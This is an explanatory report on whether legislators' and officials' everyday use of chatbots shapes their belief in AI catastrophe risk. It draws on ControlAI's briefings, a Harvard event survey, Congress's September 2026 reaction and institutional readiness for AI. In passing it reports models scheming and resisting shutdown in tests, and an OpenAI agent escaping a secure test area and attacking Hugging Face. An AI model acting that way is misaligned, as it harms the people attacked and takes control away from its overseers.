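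A speech is useful evidence of a legislator's beliefs only if the legislator chose what to put in it. Suppose 100 members write their speeches on AI risk with a chatbot and 100 write theirs without one. In each group, 20 members are worried about extinction and say so. The chatbot adds a line about extinction to a quarter of the other 80 speeches in the first group, and the members leave it in. Now 40% of the first group mention extinction, compared with 20% of the second. A researcher could conclude that using AI makes legislators more worried, even though both groups are equally worried. If the chatbot tended to remove such lines, the researcher could make the opposite error.

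Legislators often use other people's words in debates. In June, Lord Taylor warned that using AI for friendship could reduce people's incentives to maintain human relationships, with negative long-term social consequences. The House of Lords Library (2026) had used almost the same words in its briefing for the debate. A member who reads out someone else's sentence is at least willing to have it on the record, and may well agree with it.

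Anyone can compare Taylor's speech with the Library's briefing, but a chatbot's draft usually stays on the member's own computer. Lord Knight's speech is easier to interpret because he said that Claude had summarized philosophy for him. His warning about superintelligence referred to news from the day before, so it was probably his own. If legislators routinely disclosed this much, researchers could exclude the passages that AI had drafted and see which legislators use it.

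## Briefings, talks and public warnings as rival causes

The British legislators who warned of catastrophe in debates mostly cited experts, not their own use of AI. What officials hear from other people may therefore affect their beliefs more than using a chatbot does. In Britain, a campaign group persuaded between a third and a half of the legislators it briefed to sign a statement that mentions extinction. In the US, dozens of members of Congress called for action within days of a warning from inside Anthropic. But a signature or a speech is only indirect evidence of belief, and there appears to be no published trial comparing officials who were briefed about AI catastrophe with officials who were not.

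### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI is an advocacy group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez (2025), one of the group's policy advisers, describes meetings with members of the UK Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025. One in three agreed to support the group's campaign publicly.

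García Martínez recommends starting with a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. She shows legislators the list of people who signed it, then explains what worries them. Her main points are that developers grow AI systems instead of building them line by line and don't really understand how the systems work. She also describes tests in which models schemed, and points out that the makers of bridges, drugs and aircraft must first show that their products are safe.

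*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that legislators were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive people or resist shutdown. They wouldn't have learned this from using a chatbot.

García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of these legislators were only somewhat familiar with AI, largely through occasional use of tools like ChatGPT for basic tasks such as help with a speech. Even if all of the other 15–20% signed, at least about 40% of the signatures came from legislators who were only somewhat familiar with AI, so heavy use can't be necessary for signing.

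She thinks this light use made her job harder. One staffer told her that ChatGPT is "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!", and she found that view relatively common. Legislators who had asked ChatGPT to write a speech in their own style were often surprised by the result, but she doubts it gave them a sense of what much more capable AI would be like. She jokes that seeing one robot do a backflip is more effective than any polished pitch.

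This is the most direct account of how officials' own use of AI affects their belief in advanced-AI risk, and it suggests that the risk is harder to believe in when the tools they use don't impress them. But it is one advocate's impression from meetings where she was trying to persuade people, and the models have improved a great deal since. She doesn't report whether frequent users were more or less likely to sign. ControlAI could find out by asking legislators, before each briefing, how often they use AI.

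### What the signatures show

By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to legislators and the rest only to staff, and the campaign had over 100 supporters. In an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people write about AI safety, lgonza and a colleague report 125 signatures and more than 160 meetings by May 2026. About 48.5% of the legislators who didn't already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

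The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won the support of 246 legislators in about five and a half years, roughly half ControlAI's yearly rate. But the assessment isn't independent. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI had a chance to comment on the draft. The authors disclose this and also argue that ControlAI should get more money.

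Their figures suggest that many legislators signed for reasons other than a briefing. If 48.5% of about 160 meetings produced a signature, meetings account for at most about 80 of the 125 supporters. By their estimate, emails from constituents brought in another 5 to 10. García Martínez adds that growth sped up after the first 40 or 50 supporters, because they introduced colleagues and other legislators found it easier to join people they trusted. Signing because a trusted colleague did can be reasonable, but such a signature is weak evidence of how the legislator personally judges the risk.

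A legislator who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign the whole statement, and so could one who doubts that anyone will ever build superintelligence. Its first sentence repeats what Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have said about extinction. The next two praise specialized AI and warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The last calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

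The signatures also don't measure a change in belief. People who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues to begin with, and ControlAI didn't publish any measure of what they believed before the meeting. A fairer test would randomly delay half of the briefings by a few months and survey everyone before the delayed briefings begin. With 140 legislators, it could reliably detect a difference of about 24 percentage points between the two groups. That is enough if a briefing really raises the share who sign from almost zero to a third.

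Before the campaign began, staffers and MPs told García Martínez that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". Research on the public partly supports their prediction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the worst theme for mobilizing them, while jobs and children were the best. Legislators may respond differently, or a meeting with time for questions may work better than a short message.

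lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. If briefings influence beliefs, the industry meetings may have made ministers less worried about AI risk. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence in September 2026. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. It may have had reasons unrelated to lobbying, such as not wanting to fall behind other countries.

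### An evening at Harvard

One study measured belief in advanced-AI risk before and after people heard the case for it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, covers an event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

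Among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the share who put the risk at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change, because 61% gave the same answer twice. People chose between seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another.

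People who knew the arguments already changed their estimates less.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (by their own description) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

All the groups had similar estimates before the event, so a higher starting point doesn't explain why the people who knew the subject well changed their estimates less. They had probably heard most of the material before. If officials respond as this audience did, the legislators ControlAI met would be among the easiest to persuade, though the table's top row contains only 15 people and its bottom row only 10.

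The attendees had chosen to hear a talk about AI killing everyone, and their median estimate beforehand was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. Only about half of the roughly 180 attendees answered both surveys. There was no control group, so some of the rise could have come from answering the same question twice or from wanting to agree with the speaker. But little else happened to them in that hour, so the event probably caused most of the change in their answers.

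Kestin and Soares did not survey the audience again later, and they did not ask how often people used AI. "Familiarity" in their study means familiarity with the arguments about risk.

### Emails to state legislators

Researchers have run one large randomized experiment on how officials respond to information about AI, but it didn't measure beliefs. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the experiment, in which the researchers and a nonpartisan think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators in late 2021. Each legislator received one of six messages, chosen at random. Some messages contained a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. Others contained neutral facts, and a control message only introduced the think tank.

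The researchers recorded whether legislators clicked on the material, registered for a webinar or attended one. Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control message, and facts did about as well. The 30% is relative, so if 10 in 100 legislators engaged with the control message, 13 in 100 would engage with a story. Legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more likely to respond.

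The messages dealt with the economy, competition with China and social harms, not catastrophe. A legislator can also click on a story without changing their opinion, and the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT came out. It does show that researchers can run a randomized trial on every state legislator in the country if the trial requires only email.

Experiments on lobbying are a reason to be careful with campaigners' own accounts of their influence. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments in two state legislatures, none of which found an effect. The experiments weren't about AI, but a lobbyist on any issue sees only which legislators came to agree, not how many would have done so anyway.

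### September 2026 in Congress

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months, posted that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Several current employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action by the end of that week. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, the Florida Republican whose aide had pasted in Claude's answer, also wanted a special session on AI.

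Others dismissed the warnings. A senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, called fears of AI wiping out humanity overstated and said that companies could "self-police". President Trump called the issue a "hoax". Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, disagreed that it was a hoax but still wanted regulation to start with the industry.

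Members pressed several bills, which differ a lot in how far they would go.

| Sponsors | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risk, and override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers, including loss of control |
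| Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the government order shutdowns |
| John Kennedy (R) | Require a kill switch that companies control |
| Bernie Sanders (I) and Greg Casar (D) | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence |

Some of this was under way before Coxon's post. Members had introduced a bipartisan kill-switch bill by late July (Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). The warnings brought such proposals much more attention, but not enough support to pass. On 16 September, Kennedy tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul blocked it (Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Kennedy had said that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections (Everett and Gold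 (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

The concern continued after the elections. In late November, leading Democrats demanded new restrictions after Axios reported on safety alarms inside AI companies, according to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026). On 1 December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Only the president can formally declare one, as *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) points out, but Sanders will have a Democratic majority behind him when he tries again in January. He also told CNN that people in the Senate "are beginning to wake up", according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), which reports that AI bills, including ones on kill switches, are still in committee.

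### Did using AI make the warnings believable?

Congress's own use of AI can't explain why so many members spoke up that week. Use had been growing for years, and even if the share of members using AI were rising by 20 percentage points a year, it would have risen by less than 0.2 points in three days. Something more sudden must have set off the reaction, and Coxon's post is the obvious candidate.

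In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from a secure test area and attacked the AI startup Hugging Face, and OpenAI reportedly took a week to notice. In a letter that September, Hawley and Blumenthal gave incidents with rogue agents as the reason for acting, writing that these had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Members of Congress were also two months from an election, with voters increasingly hostile to AI.

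Also, the change that week was in what members said, which may not be what they believed. A member who had privately feared AI for a year might have waited to say so until it was less risky or more likely to get on the news.

One can reasonably argue that use still mattered, because it made the warnings believable. The heads of the leading AI companies signed the extinction statement in 2023. Yet when ControlAI started its campaign in late 2024, only one sitting legislator in the world, Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI, according to lgonza and the co-author. In 2026, a researcher with four months at Anthropic was enough to alarm dozens of members. Perhaps by then they had seen for themselves what AI could do. The staffer who thought ChatGPT was only good for recipes would probably have laughed at Coxon, while someone whose assistant had just done a day's research might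 have taken him seriously. If so, use made members receptive and the warning set off their alarm, and the suddenness of that alarm wouldn't prove that use was irrelevant.

The split between the parties counts against the argument that using AI made the warnings more believable. The Penta survey found that Republican policymakers use AI more than Democratic ones, so Republicans should have responded more, other things being equal, but most of those who responded were Democrats. The parties' situations also differed, however, because the Republicans' own president opposed regulation and their leaders would have had to pass it. Individual cases are weak evidence too, since Elizabeth Warren, who uses ChatGPT, and Sanders, who isn't known to use AI regularly, both backed a pause that month.

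Much besides the use of AI tools had changed since 2023. Models had become far more capable, agents had attacked real companies, and the public had grown more worried. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Members could have learned all of this from the news. Using AI may have helped some of them believe the warnings, but the events of September can be explained without it.

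### How the changes compare

The table sets these changes beside the best experiment on use and the survey of local officials by Hatz and colleagues.

| What people experienced | Who | What was measured | Change | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour of work with ChatGPT | UK adults | Agree that AI seriously threatens humanity | −10 points | Random |
| An hour-long event about extinction | Harvard audience | Put the risk at 40% or more | +8 points | None |
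| ControlAI's briefing | UK legislators | Signed the statement | A third at first, about half by May 2026 | None |
| An email with a story about AI | US state legislators | Clicks and webinar sign-ups | +30% (relative) | Random |
| The year in which ChatGPT came out | US local officials | Expect a negative long-run impact | +20 points | None |
| The warnings of September 2026 | Members of Congress | Publicly called for urgent action | Dozens in a few days | None |

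The first two rows are the easiest to compare, since both give the share of people who saw a serious danger to humanity. Half an hour of use lowered that share about as much as an hour of argument raised it. But the UK participants were using a 2023 model, and the Harvard audience had come to hear about extinction. The questions also used different thresholds. Someone who puts the risk at 10% might well call it a serious threat, but wouldn't count as worried in the Harvard figure.

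The other rows can't be converted into the same units. Five dozen members would be 11% of Congress, but that counts the people who spoke, and nobody knows how many were already worried the week before. The row for local officials covers a year of events and measures general attitude.

The amount of exposure differs too. A briefing happens once, but officials may use a chatbot every working day for years. Warnings can also repeat, as they did from September to December.

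Researchers could test the two causes together by randomly giving some state legislators an AI agent for a few months, some a briefing on AI risk, some both and some neither. Comparing the groups would show whether using the agent makes a briefing more convincing, as the dry-wood argument predicts, or less. The trial would need about 4,900 legislators, or about 1,770 if the researchers measured beliefs well at the start. Detecting an 8-point change in the briefing's effect takes four times as many people as detecting an 8-point effect of the agent alone.

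## What adoption does for an institution's readiness

Everyday use of AI tools could make an institution better or worse at dealing with AI even if it changed no official's beliefs about catastrophe. An institution is ready if it can notice AI's dangers, understand them and act on them in time. That depends on its staff, rules, information and powers as well as on how worried its members are.

An institution can become more competent without its members becoming more concerned. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that the federal government should work out where AI is heading, partly so it can help the technology progress and remove regulations in advance. A government that took this advice might understand AI far better and worry about it no more. Concern can also rise without any gain in competence. In one week of September 2026, dozens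 of members of Congress called for urgent action, but Congress ended the week with the same staff and powers.

Concern and competence are still connected, because legislators who see no danger are unlikely to fund efforts to look for it, and frightened legislators who don't understand AI may ban the wrong thing.

### Which parts of readiness use can build

| Part of readiness | Likely effect of everyday use | Reason |
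|---|---|---|
| Staff who understand AI systems | Some improvement | Staff learn what the tools do well and badly, but little about how companies build and test them |
| Evidence about unreleased models | None | Companies and testers hold this evidence, and a chatbot license doesn't include it |
| Rules for the institution's own use | Some improvement | Use gives managers a reason to write rules, but staff can use the tools without reading them |
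| Independence from suppliers | Worse, unless offices can easily switch | Offices arrange their work around one company's product |
| Power to act quickly | Almost none | Chatbots speed up drafting, while votes and legal authority decide what happens |

The evidence for these judgments is uneven. The best comes from federal agencies, where use of AI has grown much faster than expertise. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, five times as many as in 2023, though clearer reporting instructions explain some of the rise. Agencies advertised 318 technical jobs mentioning AI in 2024, but only 160 full-time roles explicitly requiring AI expertise from the start of 2025 to the report's publication in April 2026. Contractors helped develop 72% of the systems now in full use for which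 agencies reported a developer.

Agencies' reporting on AI safeguards has also lagged behind their use of AI. Agencies must describe their tests and safeguards for "high-impact" uses, in which AI output is the main basis for a decision or action with serious effects. Some of the required information is missing for more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use. An agency may have run the tests without reporting them, but people outside it can't check.

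The last row of the table is the easiest to defend. A chatbot might cut the time an aide needs to draft a bill from a week to an afternoon, but faster drafting would not have saved Senator Kennedy's kill-switch bill, which failed in September because one senator objected to it.

### The case for adopting AI sooner

Some people who worry about advanced AI want governments to use more of it. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, published by the research group Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argues that a government that falls behind the companies it oversees won't be able to respond to an AI emergency. Events may move too fast for officials working at their normal speed, and regulators without good tools may not understand what AI companies and their systems are doing. Agencies also can't catch up at the last minute, because they need time to buy tools, train staff and update sensitive computer systems.

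Vaintrob expects the gap to widen. If AI progress accelerates, a government that stays two years behind will fall further behind in what its tools can do. Suppose the best tools can now do tasks that take a person one hour, and this length doubles every year. The government's tools can do 15-minute tasks, a gap of 45 minutes. Three years later, the best tools can do eight-hour tasks and the government's can do two-hour tasks, a gap of six hours. But in both years, the government's tools can do tasks a quarter as long as the best tools can. Whether the government is worse off depends on the job. A constant ratio may be tolerable for reading companies' filings, but not for stopping an attack that only the newest systems can detect.

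Her argument about rushed adoption is more convincing. A government that holds back today may still adopt AI in a hurry after a crisis, with less time for testing and a weaker bargaining position with suppliers. The systems will also be more capable by then, so deployment mistakes will be more dangerous. This forecast is untested, but it doesn't depend on whether using AI makes officials more or less worried about it.

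Another argument for Congress adopting AI is that other people's use of it creates more work for congressional offices. The Brennan Center's *Congress Must Keep Pace with AI* (2024) describes software advertised to lobbyists that could search the 2,500-page defense bill for anything relevant to a client and send a dozen emails to congressional staff. An office that receives many such emails may need AI to get through them.

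Parts of Vaintrob's case are out of date. In April 2025 she could cite surveys in which public-sector professionals used AI less than most Americans, but the Penta survey has since found that six in ten Washington policymakers use it daily. They mostly lack access to agents. *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* (Chen, 2026) reports that Senate rules bar tools that can open the chamber's internal drives or email on their own. This protects the Senate's data, but it also keeps staff from learning how agents behave. The Senate could avoid this conflict by letting staff try agents on separate computers that hold no Senate data.

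### The case against relying on adoption

The most obvious danger is dependence on the companies that Congress is supposed to regulate. Quartz (2026) traces ChatGPT's lead in congressional offices to 2023, when the House Digital Service gave 40 paid accounts to aides from both parties. OpenAI also worked with the Congressional Management Foundation to train senior House and Senate staff to use ChatGPT. OpenAI spent $1 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, and Anthropic spent nearly $1.6 million.

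Dependence on AI tools could affect regulation without a company or its chatbot persuading anyone. Suppose Congress gives the government the power to shut down a dangerous model, and several hundred congressional offices run their correspondence on that model. Shutting it down would disrupt Congress, so members might wait longer than they should. There is little sign of this so far. Warren uses ChatGPT and still backed a pause on advanced AI, but she uses it to look up facts and could easily give that up.

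Vaintrob recognizes this danger. She suggests backup systems, staff who can take over if the AI fails, and separating the people who buy AI from those who regulate it. She also warns that even steady adoption could backfire if it desensitizes decision-makers to the risks of AI in government. One reader who replied to *The AI Adoption Gap* on the Effective Altruism Forum still wanted a more thorough discussion of the downsides, beginning with dependence.

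Congress may be more vulnerable to desensitization than NASA was in Diane Vaughan's study. NASA followed its own procedures, but a congressional office that doesn't know its rules will find it even harder to notice when its habits have drifted from them.

Offices may also mistake skill with chatbots for knowledge of risk. The aide who writes the best prompts can become the office's "AI person" and then advise on a bill about loss of control over AI, even if she has never read the results of a safety test. About half of the local officials Hatz and colleagues asked in 2023 said they felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. If skill with a chatbot makes officials feel informed when they aren't, it makes the institution less ready, because people who think they understand a subject stop asking for help.

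### How Congress adopted chatbots

Congress began cautiously. In March 2024 the House barred its staff from using the commercial version of Copilot, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). That September it adopted an AI policy. Its chief administrative officer reviews AI tools for particular uses, and the Committee on House Administration then approves them (Nextgov's *House of Representatives adopts baseline policy for AI use*, 2024).

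A year later, the House was promoting Copilot, which it had previously barred. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reports that the House would offer, for a year, up to 6,000 licenses for a version with extra data protections that can connect to a user's email and files. Offices could sign up from January 2026. About half of the licenses are now in use, and the House has extended the deal. House staff may also use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The Senate approved Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini in March 2026 and offered each employee a free license for either Gemini or ChatGPT, according to FedScoop.

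The House has sensible written rules. Staff may not enter constituents' personal information into a chatbot, make deepfakes, use AI for personnel decisions or let it finalize legislation. The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* adds that a manager must approve some uses, such as drafting a letter to a constituent or a member's talking points. In theory, staff who break the rules could lose access to AI, lose their jobs or go to prison.

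But when The Washington Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers for a 2026 investigation, it found that most of them didn't know the rules on using AI. A former senior Republican aide described his office's use of ChatGPT and Claude as "a free-for-all". Another aide had loaded years of text messages into a personal Claude account and wasn't sure what the rules allowed. Nobody the Post asked knew of either chamber formally disciplining anyone over AI use. The House relies on staff to report themselves or their colleagues, so it would probably not find out about a serious violation, though perhaps there have been none. Among state civil servants in the Hoover Institution survey, 51% did not know whether their organization had a policy on generative AI.

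After a year of widespread use, congressional staff still haven't learned a short list of rules about their own chatbots. Those rules are a small test of the skills needed to regulate AI, which also involves writing a rule, telling people about it and finding out whether they follow it. Congress would normally leave the harder job of regulating AI to a specialist agency, which might do better.

Training has also been thin. FedScoop's *Congressional panel outlines five guardrails for AI use in House* reports that a House panel named education and testing among its principles for using AI. But Aubrey Wilson, who trains congressional staff for the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation, told appropriators that the House's AI Center of Excellence had operated without dedicated staff or money (*Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, 2026).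 She said the House's own training, delivered by Microsoft, began only in February 2026, and that staff in every session she runs feel behind and unsure what they may do. She also told AEI that some members have banned AI from their offices entirely.

Wilson asked for $1 million for an independent House office to train members and staff, $500,000 to speed up reviews of new tools, and $650,000 for eight support agencies to test AI products. Those reviews can take more than a year, and some applicants never get a formal reply. Her organization works in this area and has an interest in Congress taking it seriously, but the requests total only $2.15 million, less than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying in three months.

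Her proposal would also help with independence, because each support agency would have to compare at least two products before committing to one. The Library of Congress wants to go further and has asked for $5.4 million for its own AI platform, where it could manage models for the Congressional Research Service, Congress's in-house think tank (Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026)). Wilson doubts this would work. She thinks the Library's insistence on perfect accuracy could leave an expensive platform unused, and that custom models would be out of date before anyone received them. If she is right, Congress should make sure it can switch suppliers quickly rather than try to do without them.

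### Does oversight require keeping pace?

People familiar with House operations told the Post that the House adopted AI quickly partly to keep up with the executive branch. One of them said that if Congress doesn't keep pace, "then we're not performing effective oversight." House rules similarly call for AI tools that support oversight through faster drafting and analysis, according to POPVOX Foundation's *Next Steps on New AI Rules*.

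This argument holds when there is too much to read. If an agency uses AI to produce ten times as many documents, a committee with four aides can't check them by hand. The argument is much weaker when information is missing. A committee could have Claude read all 3,600 entries in the federal inventory in an afternoon and still not learn how agencies tested most of their high-impact systems, because the agencies didn't report it. The committee would have to demand the answers, which it could do with a letter. Similarly, AI can't help a committee read test results for unreleased models if the company keeps those results to itself.

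### One senator's policy

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has gone further than the Senate requires. She and her staff wrote a policy that lets staff use AI to "enhance and streamline" their work but not to produce final products such as floor speeches. They must take AI training, may not upload personal information about her or her constituents, and face unannounced spot checks. She told the Post that she didn't want to ban the newest tools or pretend that her young staff wouldn't use them.

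Spot checks catch common violations more reliably than rare ones. If 5% of an office's documents break the rules and a manager checks 30 at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. If only 1% do, the chance falls to 26%. Both chances are lower if the manager fails to recognize some violations, which are hard to spot when a chatbot writes fluently. The Post doesn't report what Slotkin's checks have found.

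The policy should improve the office's rules and make staff more careful. It could also inform the senator's judgment about chatbots if someone kept a record of the errors, because ten aides' combined experience is a better guide to how often a tool fails than any one aide's.

### Britain's separate efforts

In late 2024, Britain's Government Digital Service gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants for three months, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. The headline results of both evaluations concerned work rather than civil servants' beliefs about AI's dangers.

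Britain gained access to unreleased models, a different part of readiness, by creating the AI Security Institute. Giving Copilot to another 20,000 civil servants would not have produced that access. The two efforts could still help each other. A civil servant who saves 26 minutes a day with Copilot gains about three hours over seven working days, enough for an afternoon studying the institute's test results. But managers would have to set that time aside, because most people will otherwise spend it on the rest of their work.

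### Making use more informative

If an institution wants its staff's experience with AI to improve their judgment about risk, it could start with training that shows them AI failures. Many aides will never encounter a chatbot's rare serious errors, but a trainer can show them to everyone in a morning. The training should also cover failures that begin in development, such as the agent that ran to the coin's old spot, because users can't easily discover those.

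The evidence for such training is indirect and a little discouraging. In the *Safety Nudges* study, warnings made people doubt individual answers but barely reduced their overall trust in chatbots. Training may therefore make staff check their work more carefully without changing how they see AI. In the Hoover survey, 71% of the civil servants who had received training called it effective, but satisfaction ratings can't show whether it changed their views, because people can enjoy a course and learn very little about risk.

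Demonstrations of the strongest available systems would correct a different mistake. Wilson's sessions include live demonstrations, but only of models that each chamber has approved, so a Senate office doesn't see an agent at work. García Martínez's impression is that unimpressed legislators find the risk harder to believe in, which is some reason to show them more. But in the UK trial, people who had a good experience with ChatGPT became less likely to call AI a serious threat. Institutions should therefore hold demonstrations to give staff an accurate picture of what AI can do, without assuming that staff will become more worried.

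Who demonstrates an AI agent matters a great deal, because the presenter can choose which attempts to show. An agent that completes a task one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, so a company could show only a success and make the agent look reliable. A campaign group could likewise show only the one attempt in which the agent misbehaved. Independent evaluators could avoid this by announcing the number of attempts in advance and reporting all the results.

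Evaluators could also brief officials regularly on tests of models that staff can't use. No published trial appears to have tested whether such briefings change officials' beliefs, and the Harvard event and ControlAI's signatures are only weak evidence that they would. The case for repeating the briefings is somewhat stronger, because in the pilot by Velez and colleagues, a change in attitudes to social media had almost disappeared by the ninth week. If knowledge of AI risk fades at a similar rate, one briefing per Congress is far too few.

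Small meetings will probably work better than large ones. Wilson told AEI that staff in big briefings are often uncomfortable asking their real questions, so she visits offices one at a time. Individual visits take more people, but the House office she proposes could manage them with its initial staff of six. If each made four visits a week, they could reach all 435 voting members' offices in about 18 weeks. They would need evaluators' help with the material on advanced AI, since the proposal is mainly about using the tools.

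Finally, an institution could measure what its staff believe before and after a rollout. The House missed a good opportunity when it introduced Copilot in stages, because technical staff and early adopters went first, and they probably already differed from everyone else. For the next tool, it could choose the order by lottery.

The survey should measure competence as well as concern. Staff could estimate the chance of a specific catastrophe and forecast several outcomes that will be known within a year, such as whether an AI system will pass a certain published test. A standard way to score a forecast is (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the system passes, an aide who gave it a 70% chance scores 0.09 and one who gave it 20% scores 0.64.

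If staff became less worried after a year with the tool, but forecast AI's results on next year's tests no better than colleagues still waiting for it, the tool would probably have calmed them without teaching them much. If their forecasts were better, a change in their worry in either direction would deserve more attention. Forecasting next year's results well doesn't guarantee good judgment about a catastrophe decades away, but the comparison would at least show whether using AI had taught staff how quickly it is changing.
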